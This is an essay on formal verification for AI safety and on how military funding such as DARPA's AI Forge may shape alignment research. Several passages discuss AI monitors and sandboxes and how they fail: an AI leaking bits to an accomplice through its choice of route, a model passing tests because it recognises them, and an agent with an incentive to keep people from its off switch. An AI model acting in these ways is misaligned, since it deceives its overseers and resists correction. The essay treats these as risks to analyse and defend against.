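Suppose a military base uses an AI agent to recommend suppliers of spare parts. The agent runs in its own compartment on seL4. It can read a catalogue and write recommendations, but it has no capability that gives it access to the war plan or the payment system.

The base also wants a record of what the agent does. Engineers can protect that record with a method Klein described to MIRI. They put a small filter between the agent and the file system to block any request to write to the log. They can then verify the filter instead of the whole file system. If the permissions are right and seL4's assumptions about the hardware hold, the agent cannot read the plan, pay a supplier or alter the log, whatever its parameters are.

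The agent now recommends Bob's company, and Alice wants to know whether the advice is honest. She might define honest advice as naming the supplier the agent believes is best, rather than the one that really is best, because an honest adviser can be mistaken and a dishonest one can happen to be right. To check this, she would need a reliable way to find out what the agent believes. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the same obstacle to proving that a chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful. They add that "harm" is vague, and that similar problems arise with lying and with following human instructions.

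Noninterference suggests a way to avoid the question of beliefs. Let *c* be everything that ought to affect the recommendation, such as prices and delivery times. Alice could require that, for every *c*,

advice(*c*, Bob has paid for favourable treatment) = advice(*c*, Bob has not paid).

Dalrymple and colleagues allow for specifications of this type, which compare several runs of a system. Such a specification would exclude one important form of dishonesty. But an agent that always recommends the most expensive supplier would satisfy it, much as System Z satisfied the Basic Security Theorem while exposing every secret. Alice could add a condition to exclude that agent too, but she would have no obvious way to know when her list of conditions was complete.

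### The case for guarantees

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, make the boldest argument for extending formal verification to AI. However intelligent a system becomes, they write, it cannot prove a falsehood or do what is provably impossible. Checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it takes great skill, so people could let an untrusted AI write a program together with a proof that the program is safe, and run it only if a simple checker accepts the proof. George Necula proposed this arrangement, called proof-carrying code, in 1998. Tegmark and Omohundro would extend it to hardware, with chips that run only proved programs and DNA synthesisers that operate only with a proof of safety.

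They propose that a neural network discover useful methods and that AI tools then turn those methods into ordinary code with proofs, because they consider large networks "far too messy" for people to verify. The result would be the kind of program for which proof has already worked. But they also observe that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people know how to code. Their plan depends on converting such a system into verifiable code without losing what made it useful.

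Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that an AI "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". The seL4 work is a good precedent for proving that an AI cannot escape from a computer, since that is largely a matter of access, but a poor one for proving that it never lies. They acknowledge that some requirements are hard to specify, and recommend starting with easier ones, such as preventing anyone from entering a computer without valid credentials.

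Both men also contributed to the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, which sets out a broader approach called guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple worked at ARIA, which funds research of this kind through Safeguarded AI. In this approach, a world model describes how an AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks that, according to the world model, the AI will satisfy the specification.

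Suppose an AI operates the gate of a reservoir that overflows above 100 units of water. The specification is that the level must never exceed 100. According to the world model, the river adds between 0 and 3 units an hour, and an open gate releases 5 units an hour. The level is now 96, and the AI proposes keeping the gate closed for two hours.

The verifier calculates that, in the worst case, the level could reach 99 after one hour and 102 after two, so it allows the gate to stay closed for the first hour but not the second. If the gate opens after the first hour, the level can be at most 99 + 3 − 5 = 97 an hour later. The verifier does not need to inspect the AI's internals. The world model has to include every inflow that could really occur, but it does not have to predict the rain. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach written after the 2024 paper,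 calls such a model a sound overapproximation.

The world model may still be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. If the chance of an error is at most ε in each step, a plan that the verifier has proved safe for *n* steps should really be safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^*n*.

If ε is one in 1,000 per hour, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 97.6 per cent for a day but only about 0.02 per cent for a year. A 99 per cent guarantee for a year would require an ε of about one in a million. By the same rule that applied to testing agents, establishing this from records alone would take about three million hours (some 340 years) without an error. If the water arrives through a pipe that can carry no more than 3 units an hour, engineers can use the pipe's capacity as the limit instead.

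Dalrymple and colleagues have a strong reply to anyone who rejects the whole approach because models are imperfect. They argue that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so that regulators and the public can challenge them. They also point to bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later helped engineers cut the failure rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade, even though their models were still imperfect.

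### What the critics doubt

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the dangers people most want to prevent occur in the physical and social world. His main example is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs in the lander's software would not make it fail, but they did not prove that the rover would land safely. According to Dickson, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40 per cent of missions would still fail if every software fault were removed.

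His objection is harder to answer for biology. Dalrymple and colleagues had suggested an AI that could check whether a DNA sequence was safe to manufacture. Dickson replied that predicting a new virus's effects precisely would mean simulating all 36 trillion cells in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who had given feedback on the guaranteed-safe paper, said in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals required something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

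*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* offers a less demanding test. To show that a virus cannot infect people, researchers would need to check only whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would not require simulating a body, but it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. The essay acknowledges that the full plan is beyond current capabilities. The test leaves out dangers Dickson had already mentioned, such as someone using gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells. It might be well worth having, but it would prove a narrower property than "this sequence is safe".

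The two sides also disagree about how much certainty the approach is meant to provide. Dickson thought its advocates promised a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities and that the aim is a measurable limit on risk. This fairly corrects Dickson's account of the 2024 paper, though Tegmark and Omohundro had encouraged his reading by calling for systems that provably never lie.

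Dickson also raised the practical problem that, even with a valid proof about a machine, a buyer may not know whether the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor. Cryptographic certificates and tamper-resistant hardware could help, as the defenders say, but then people would have to trust those too. Chatbot users are in a worse position because they cannot inspect the computer they are connected to.

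Hidden messages pose much the same problem as covert channels did. Suppose an AI can choose among 1,024 equally good delivery routes. Its choice can convey ten bits to an accomplice, because 2^10 is 1,024, even though every route satisfies the specification. The defenders propose requiring a proof that the answer is unique. The AI could then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Over 64 requests it could still leak a 64-bit encryption key, and many useful tasks have no unique answer. The defenders accept that users might instead limit the information in the AI's choice. In practice this means deciding how much leakage to tolerate, as users of secure computers had to do by 1980.

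The defenders' largest concession is that their approach does not seem promising for building safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. They recommend it instead for well-understood systems such as power grids and supply chains. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. In the reservoir example, the pipe limits how much water can arrive, but nobody knows of a similar limit on what a message might persuade somebody to do. A model in which any message could lead a person to do anything would be sound, but the verifier would then have to block every message.

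That concession turns the dispute into a more useful one about how much valuable work AI can do in settings people can model well. Dickson himself expects formal methods to make cars and infrastructure software safer. The defenders think securing critical software would greatly reduce the harm an escaped AI or a malicious user could do, but neither side offers a way to prove that an adviser is honest.

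### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Dickson predicted that AI would help people find proofs but would help much less with models and specifications. The evidence so far mostly supports him. The defence of guaranteed safe AI reported that success rates on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. The later system for proving theorems from seL4 also started with specifications that people had written.

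However, companies have begun to write formal rules for agents. Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services, interviewed in The Cognitive Revolution's *The Great Security Update* (2025), described a product that translates an organisation's written policies into logic and checks an AI's answers against them. Suppose a company gives family leave only to employees with at least 12 months' service. An employee with 11 months' service asks an agent whether she qualifies, and it says yes. The software translates the exchange into "months = 11" and "eligible = true", and its prover finds that these contradict the rule.

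A system can reason without error and still give the wrong answer. If an employee seeking leave spent three months as a contractor before joining the staff, someone has to decide whether those months count, and the software has to translate that decision correctly. Cook told The Cognitive Revolution that a requirement to encrypt all stored data is easier to formalise than the US law on family and medical leave. He suggested that the last rule in such a system could be to ask a particular person. A proof could then show that the agent asked the employee's manager, but not that the manager made a good decision.

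Software Engineering Daily (2026) also interviewed Cook about specifying agents' behaviour in temporal logic, which can express the order of events. One rule might be that a person must approve each payment to a supplier before an agent makes it. This is a good specification because a computer can record both events, and it is much better than "the agent pays only suppliers who deserve it".

Research on world models is at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that support formal analysis as well as prediction. As agents gained experience, they would refine both the model and a simpler, symbolic version of it, and the verifier would reason about the symbolic version. Researchers had already trained models for which the simplified version's error can be measured, but the complete system is still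 a proposal.

In *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) reviewed 163 works and concluded that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or later updates. High overall accuracy can also hide a serious failure, since a model of the reservoir could be right on 999 days out of 1,000 and wrong on the day of the flood.

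### How the specialists' expectations have fared

When MIRI asked how anyone could verify an intelligent system, Kathleen Fisher suggested a simplex architecture, which avoids having to verify the system directly. A monitor watches the intelligent system and hands control to a simple backup if the system is about to leave a safe range. Engineers have to verify only the monitor, the backup and the code that switches between them. Klein recommended the same design, with a backup that might fly an aircraft home or land it.

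This advice still holds. The HACMS helicopter used a verified monitor to stay within its permitted area, and defenders of guaranteed safe AI rely on a similar arrangement. For example, if the reservoir's inflow reached 4 units, a monitor could detect that the world model was wrong and open the gate. But the design works only if a simple program can detect the danger and the system has a safe state to return to. An AI adviser that has just misled somebody has no safe state comparable to landing a helicopter, and a simple monitor would probably not detect that it had misled them.

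Klein was less accurate about how soon autonomous systems would arrive. He told MIRI that programs doing their own reasoning were "closer to science fiction than reality", partly because automated reasoning takes so much computing power even for simple problems. Companies now sell agents that make their own plans. Learned models avoid part of that difficulty by producing plausible answers without guaranteeing that each step is logically sound.

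He also said that nobody could verify the safety of a system capable of truly unexpected behaviour, and that people would have to deal with it more as they deal with other people. Companies now handle agents much as he described, with tests, supervision and limited permissions. But his general claim about verification is too strong, because his own kernel can confine a program that behaves in ways nobody expected.

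Another computer scientist, Michael Fisher, favoured giving autonomous machines a separate module that made high-level decisions explicitly, so that people could examine them. In MIRI's *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), he said that aerospace and car engineers seemed to be using such designs more often, though he had only anecdotal evidence. Many of today's agents instead use one learned model to interpret the situation and choose what to do. The AWS policy checks and DARPA's CLARA programme restore some explicit rules.

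Kathleen Fisher had also expected security to lag behind new capabilities, because new capabilities can bring in profits while security costs money. In December 2025 she compared the security of existing software to a house with its doors and windows open. She thought that AI could now help rewrite much of that software, and that how fast this happened would depend more on motivation than on technology. She also said that formal methods could help confine even a very aggressive AI. Her view has some practical importance because she was then about to become head of ARIA.

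Cook agreed but worried about what people would do with a better sandbox. Safer cars let people drive faster, he said. He had once worked for a company that kept device drivers outside its operating system's kernel for protection, then moved them back inside because some games ran too slowly. An agent's owner might also give up protection for speed by granting the agent broader permissions.

### A specification for an explanation

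Interpretability researchers need something to check their claims against. In the alarm network, "these two units always agree" is a precise claim that anyone can prove. "This signal means snow" is harder to check because it connects part of a calculation to an English word. Researchers can show that changing the signal changes the model's answer, but they still have to decide which pictures count as snowy.

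They could make a larger claim precise by writing a simpler program *E* that they say explains a model *M*. The claim might be that, for every permitted input *x*, the outputs differ by no more than some small amount δ:

|*M*(*x*) − *E*(*x*)| ≤ δ.

The explanation would then correspond to seL4's abstract specification, and the model to its C code. Anyone who proved the claim could study the explanation instead of the model. They would still need a second proof that the explanation has the property they want, such as ignoring bribes, because an accurate explanation might describe a dishonest model.

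As a related alternative to their own approach, Dalrymple and colleagues describe extracting an understandable policy from a network and proving it safe. They warn that the policy may be more complicated than the world it acts in. The rules of chess, for instance, are much shorter than a program that plays chess well.

The requirement that is hardest to meet is "for every permitted input". An explanation could match a model on every test and still miss a backdoor, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that some backdoors are cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Small differences between the explanation and the model also add up over long answers, as small chances of error do in Dijkstra's formula for large programs.

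### Kernels and definitions

Work on sandboxes, permissions, tamper-proof logs and simple monitors closely resembles kernel verification. People can specify what such a component should do, and it can be small enough to verify even when the model it confines is not. Guaranteed safe AI belongs partly in this group when it is used to control something like a reservoir, although its proofs also depend on physical measurements, which the kernel's proofs did not need.

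Research on honesty, harm, intent and faithful explanations is closer to the search for a definition of security in the 1970s and 1980s. Faster theorem provers will not settle what these terms should mean, though AI could help by finding cases where two proposed definitions conflict. System Z helped computer security in much the same way by showing researchers what their definition had left out.

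The earlier researchers could at least start from the military's rules on classified documents. The nearest equivalents for honest advice are probably the professional codes of doctors and lawyers, which people have to interpret.

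## How sponsors' aims shape research, and what that predicts for alignment

Who pays researchers partly determines whether they work on sandboxes or on the meaning of honesty. Military funding raised the same issue in American physics after the Second World War, on a much larger scale, and historians have long disagreed about how it affected the field.

### Did the money bend physics?

In a lecture drawing on a 1987 article by Paul Forman, the MIT historian of physics Kaiser (2020) said that American spending on basic physics research grew 25-fold over about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. In 1949, defence-related agencies provided 96 per cent of the money. These included the Atomic Energy Commission, a nominally civilian body responsible for nuclear weapons. Congress created the NSF in 1950 as a civilian alternative, but by 1954 the defence share had risen to 98 per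 cent.

Forman argued that this money turned physicists from trying to understand the laws of nature toward technical feats and devices. Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990) that the military had not lured them away from some "true basic physics". He describes a subject that flourished and diversified, with particle physics growing alongside the electronics that the armed services needed.

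Kevles and Forman were partly using different baselines. Kevles compared physics with what it would have been without military funding. Forman's criticism is strongest if the country could have spent the same money on physics research with other aims.

Suppose 100 people work on alignment, 40 on control by the operator and 60 on wider questions, such as when a system should refuse an order. An agency pays for 100 more, 90 on control and 10 on the wider questions. The share of people working on the wider questions falls from 60 to 35 per cent, but their number rises from 60 to 70. Kevles could point to the ten extra people, while Forman could ask what the other 90 would have studied if the agency had not set the topics. Both would have to count it as a loss if the agency hired people away from the wider questions and their number fell below 60.

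Extended to alignment, the two historians' arguments lead to different expectations. If Forman is right, we should expect agency money to produce many monitors, sandboxes and benchmarks, and researchers to gradually come to think that these are what alignment is. If Kevles is right, we should expect researchers to keep their own questions, describe them in the sponsor's vocabulary in grant applications, and do more research of every kind.

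Later work partly supports both sides. Bromberg (2006), in *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America*, studied the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, fields that had served as prime examples of distortion, and found that those who worked on military devices were also pursuing fundamental problems. According to Physics Today's *Cold war science*, half of the research money the Office of Naval Research gave out went to nonmilitary work, mostly at universities. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *New Perspectives on Science and the Cold War*, add that patrons did not always get the results they expected. Researchers on one military-funded project interviewed Soviet refugees and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe.

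A sponsor can choose which questions researchers study while leaving them free to reach their own answers. In *Science on a Mission*, Oreskes argues that this happened in oceanography, which the US Navy supported heavily after the Second World War. The Navy needed to know how sound travels under water because submarines use sound to communicate and their enemies use it to find them. It paid for many measurements of temperature and salinity, which affect sound, and took much less interest in marine life.

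In *L'océan sous surveillance*, a review of Oreskes's book, Jouvenet (2022) retells a small example of how a sponsor's aims shape research. In 1965 an American oceanographer proposed using Alvin, a deep-diving submersible built with Navy money, to look for a giant squid in its natural surroundings. The Navy refused, and a Japanese team was the first to succeed, 40 years later. A much more serious omission was climate change, which Oreskes argues oceanographers could have made a central subject at any time from the 1950s through the 1970s. Jouvenet finds Oreskes convincing but notes that she draws large conclusions from only a few research centres.

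In another review, *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge read the book as a study of what happens when one institution has a near-monopoly on funding. DARPA has no such hold on alignment. The AI companies employ many of the researchers and own the most capable models, so they are better placed than any agency to shape alignment as the Navy shaped oceanography. The history therefore predicts that AI Forge will have weaker effects than its closest parallels might suggest.

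### Operator control before wider interests

Sponsors tend to get research on the property they need. The Orange Book concentrated on confidentiality, although banks wanted integrity, and a military sponsor of alignment will probably fund operator control before it funds protection for anyone else's interests. AI Forge fits this pattern so far. Its agenda uses operator intent as the standard for judging systems, and DARPA says the programme should help "steer the broader AI community" towards capabilities that national security needs.

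However, research on a narrow practical problem can produce broader knowledge. The Navy's sonar worked badly near the thermocline, a layer where water temperature changes quickly with depth. Watkins and Ohnesorge describe how this problem drew attention to the layer, which almost everyone else had ignored, and contributed to a theory of deep-ocean circulation. Alvin's builders intended it for rescue and underwater warfare, but scientists later used it to study the volcanic sea floor, and such research led to the discovery of hydrothermal vents and the life around them. Similarly, a method for finding out why an agent disobeyed an order might also help explain why it obeyed a bad one.

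AI Forge also leaves researchers time for their own interests. According to GovSignals, a lead investigator has to spend only 20 per cent of their working time on a project. A professor could work on sandboxes for the programme and still have time to study whether an AI should ever refuse an order.

Asking the researchers whether the money had influenced them would be a poor test. Oreskes found that oceanographers pretended to the Navy that their projects had military uses, but also that many later described military projects as if curiosity alone had inspired them, which some may have believed.

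Better evidence would come from comparing the papers of teams that narrowly won AI Forge awards with those of teams that narrowly missed them, over the five years before and the five years after. If the winners moved away from questions about refusal, law and third parties while the others did not, this would support Forman. If both groups continued much as before, the result would favor Kevles. With so few awards a year, it would take a number of cycles to tell a real difference from chance.

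A sponsor can also affect whether the public later trusts the researchers. When oceanographers proposed to track the warming of the sea by timing sounds sent across it, environmentalists objected that the noise might harm marine mammals. The oceanographers dismissed this as ignorant and emotional, even when the critics were marine biologists, and were stunned when a Californian court ruled against them. Oreskes thinks that after decades of studying the ocean as a theatre of war, they could not convincingly present themselves as guardians of the life in it. Alignment researchers who have worked mainly for the military could also struggle to be believed if they are later asked whether a civilian system is safe.

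### General tools outlast the systems

The A1 computers found very few buyers. But people used ACL2, the successor to the Boyer–Moore prover, to verify a processor in the 2000s, and the seL4 team used noninterference three decades after two researchers at SRI had defined it. There are similar examples in other fields. According to Physics Today, the historian Benjamin Wilson argues that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to nonlinear optics, the study of how materials respond to very intense light. Heyck and Kaiser mention that game theory, which analysts developed to study war, later became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology.

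If alignment follows this pattern, the agents that AI Forge teams build for particular missions will soon be forgotten, but some of their general methods will survive. The licensing terms should help those methods survive. GovSignals says the programme encourages teams to use Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source licence. Teams must also disclose any existing intellectual property they build on, so later users are less likely to discover that an essential part belongs to someone else.

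Alignment funding may not produce tools that last as long as those from formal methods. A theorem prover lasts because the rules of logic stay the same, but a tool for interpreting a neural network may depend on how one generation of models works. A team with twelve months and a demonstration to prepare also has little reason to make its software easy for other people to maintain. The historical record may also overstate how often funded tools last, since people remember the ones that did.

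The code should be public, so outsiders can check this prediction. In 2030 they could try the software from the first projects on a model released after those projects ended. The prediction would be wrong if hardly any of the software worked, or if nobody outside the original teams had ever used it.

### Funding that starts and stops

The Air Force's secure version of Multics ended when its funding collapsed in 1976, and CSIRO disbanded the seL4 group in 2021. The Navy treated oceanographers similarly. Jouvenet quotes Oreskes's finding that the Navy abandoned projects once they no longer seemed useful to it, even when scientists insisted that the projects had intellectual value. In the 1970s the Navy changed its funding policy, and oceanographers had to find new reasons for the public to support them.

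Students are especially exposed to such changes because they commit to a field years before they look for a job. Kaiser shows that after the war, the number of physics doctorates awarded each year in the United States grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. When the boom ended, the number in physics also fell much more sharply than in any other field. The number of people of graduate-school age was rising at the time, so a shortage of young people does not explain the fall.

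AI Forge's awards last one year, and DARPA revises the challenges every six months. A doctoral student who needs five years of support would have to win five awards in a row. If each application after the first succeeds independently with probability *r*, a student who has won the first award has an *r*⁴ chance of winning the other four. This is 41 per cent if *r* is 0.8, and 13 per cent if *r* is 0.6. DARPA might also drop the student's topic, even if the student had won every award so far.

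Universities rarely rely on a single grant, and the programme's website lists 13 government sponsors. When the Air Force withdrew in the 1970s, ARPA kept much of the field going. Short awards also let a sponsor drop a bad idea before spending much on it, which helps in a fast-changing subject. But all 13 sponsors depend on the same federal budget, so they may all have to cut funding at once.

Research centres with permanent staff could keep work going through gaps in funding. MITRE did this for computer security, where its employees worked on the Bell–LaPadula model, a demonstration kernel and the first drafts of the evaluation criteria. But AI Forge's rules exclude national laboratories and federally funded research centres like MITRE's, even as partners on a university's team.

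Someone could test the prediction by checking what the first teams are working on three years after their awards end. The prediction would be wrong if most teams with promising results were still working on the same problem, whoever was funding them. If they had instead left the problem unsolved and moved to whatever the latest agenda favoured, the old pattern would have returned.

### Secrecy arrives with usefulness

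In the 1980s the government restricted exports of theorem provers it had endorsed. Oreskes describes a more harmful restriction from the 1950s and 1960s, when oceanographers used Navy money and ships to map the sea floor but the Navy classified the measurements. Geologists, who were better placed to interpret the measurements, could not see them. Oreskes argues that this delayed the theory of plate tectonics, which explains how the Earth's outer layer moves.

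Some oceanographers got round the rules by publishing maps that showed the general shape of the sea floor without the detailed measurements behind it. Alignment researchers could end up doing much the same. Suppose a team reports that its monitor caught 95 per cent of an agent's attempts to break out of a sandbox, but is not allowed to describe the other 5 per cent. Readers would learn that the method was promising, but not whether the failures had a common cause, which they would most need to know before using it.

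AI Forge's current terms require fundamental research and open licences, which counts against this prediction. This is weak evidence, because the prediction is about useful results and the programme has none yet.

A better reason to expect openness is that the Pentagon does not build frontier models. It depends on companies to put any safety method into their products, so it would gain little by hiding the method from them. HACMS's tools also stayed public after protecting a military helicopter. Still, an agency could share a method only with eight companies, under a confidentiality agreement. The companies might prefer that, since they have their own secrets. Some secrecy would also be reasonable, because a list of attacks that still work against a deployed system is more useful to an attacker than to most researchers.

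The prediction should therefore be tested only after a defence or intelligence agency adopts a method from the programme. If independent researchers can still get the code, the test results and a fair account of the failures, the prediction is wrong for that method. New export controls on interpretability or control tools would be strong evidence that the prediction was right.

### Paying for research and then buying something else

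Government buyers in the 1980s asked for secure computers, then waived the requirement and bought ordinary ones. AI Forge's published process likewise does not commit any sponsor to use the results of the projects. GovSignals lists the steps, which begin with a university's expression of interest and end with a demonstration to the governing council.

The Orange Book failed because buyers had to choose between an ordinary computer and a secure one that was older, slower and more expensive. AI agencies may avoid this problem. If an AI company builds a control method into its standard model, every customer gets it, including those who would never have asked for it. The features required for a C2 rating spread in roughly this way. But the company then decides how strong the protection is, and it will be tempted to weaken anything that makes the model slower or less helpful.

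If an agency refused or delayed a purchase because the seller could not supply the kind of evidence AI Forge had developed, that would count more strongly against the prediction than a written requirement. A written requirement alone would not refute it, because the Orange Book was also one. If agencies still waived such evidence for most of their AI agents in the early 2030s, they would be repeating the mistake.

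### Would companies have paid anyway?

DARPA justifies the programme partly by claiming that the problems it addresses lack an immediate commercial payoff, which is doubtful for at least some of them. For example, if an AI company has to delay releasing a model because internal tests show that it does not reliably stay within the scope its users have authorised, the company has an obvious commercial reason to pay for research on control.

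Staying within an authorised scope is very close to what DARPA means by following operator intent, so agency money is most likely to duplicate commercial research on the property the agency cares about most. Duplication is less likely in research on agents that handle several levels of classification, and on questions about people who are neither the operator nor a paying customer. AI Forge addresses agents that handle several levels of classification but largely leaves out the questions about these people.

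Companies may still not pay for everything that matters. The company in this example might repair its model without learning why it failed, or learn why and not share the explanation. A company's immediate need is for its model to pass its tests, but passing is evidence of safety only if the tests are good. An AI that behaved well because it recognised the tests could pass them and still be dangerous.

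The sums involved are hard to compare because AI companies do not normally report alignment as a separate expense. Any boundary would also be arbitrary, since teaching a chatbot to follow instructions is both alignment research and product development. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) said in February 2025 that it expected to spend about $40 million on technical AI safety research over five months. Britain's Alignment Project began that July with £15 million and backing from companies including Anthropic. Ten AI Forge projects at the first cycle's limit would cost $15 million. These figures cover different periods and kinds of work, but they suggest that AI Forge is one of several substantial funders of outside research, with a share far below the 96 per cent that defence agencies had in physics.

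The amount of a grant can also overstate what it adds, because other funders may respond by spending less on the same subject. Suppose DARPA gives a university $1.5 million to study how to interrupt a misbehaving agent, and a company that had planned to spend $1 million on the same problem decides to wait for the results. Total spending on the problem rises by only $500,000.

Even then, the public might gain more than this subtraction implies, because the university will publish its work, while the company might have kept its own private. DARPA also promises academics access to frontier models and large amounts of computing power, which few universities could afford. Researchers whose salaries don't depend on selling a model could then test whether it can be controlled, and report if it can't. In this respect, AI Forge may do more to make research independent than to increase the amount of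 it. But frontier companies provide some of the access, and they could provide less after an embarrassing result.

### Is control by the operator a safe thing to fund?

People who worry about advanced AI have their own reasons for wanting it to obey. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues argued in *Corrigibility* (2015) that an AI with almost any goal would have an incentive to resist correction. Suppose an agent scores one point for each spare part it delivers. If it expects to deliver 100 more parts unless somebody switches it off, it has a reason to keep people away from the switch.

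Its designers might try to fix this by giving it points for being switched off. More than 100 points would give it a reason to get itself switched off, while exactly 100 would leave it indifferent, with no incentive to report a broken switch. Soares and colleagues examined proposals of this sort and found none that met all their requirements.

On this view, control comes before every other aim. If developers give an AI the wrong values, including a wrong idea of when to refuse orders, they can correct the mistake only if the AI lets them. DARPA likewise presents its research on control as groundwork for "maintaining meaningful human control" over more capable future systems.

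Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), describe the opposite danger, that AI systems might obey someone trying to seize power. Seizing power by force has required the help of many people, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd. A leader whose AI systems could do the soldiers' work, and always obeyed, would no longer need the soldiers' consent. Giving an operator better control over AI therefore makes a coup easier if the operator is the one planning it. They want developers to build systems that refuse to help with such plans, and they want rules that stop a few people from controlling military AI by themselves.

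The two positions conflict less over stopping an AI than over directing it. An agent could always allow people to switch it off and still refuse to attack a parliament. DARPA's challenge on correcting agents while they run includes methods of both kinds. One is revoking an agent's access to a tool, which can only reduce what it is able to do. Another is activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals as it works. An operator could use steering to correct an agent's mistake or to override its refusal. Research on revoking tool access is therefore fairly safe to fund whoever the sponsor is, but the safety of funding research on steering depends heavily on who will have access to it.

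Retraining is the hardest case. People must be able to change an AI's values if those values turn out to be wrong, but whoever can do that can also train away its refusals. One partial answer is to require several people to agree. Suppose each of three officials has a 1 per cent chance of approving an abusive change, and any two can authorise it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least two approve is

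3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³,

or about 0.03 per cent, roughly one-thirtieth of the risk with a single official. If all three owe their jobs to the commander who wants the change, they will not decide independently, and the risk could be almost as high as if he decided alone.
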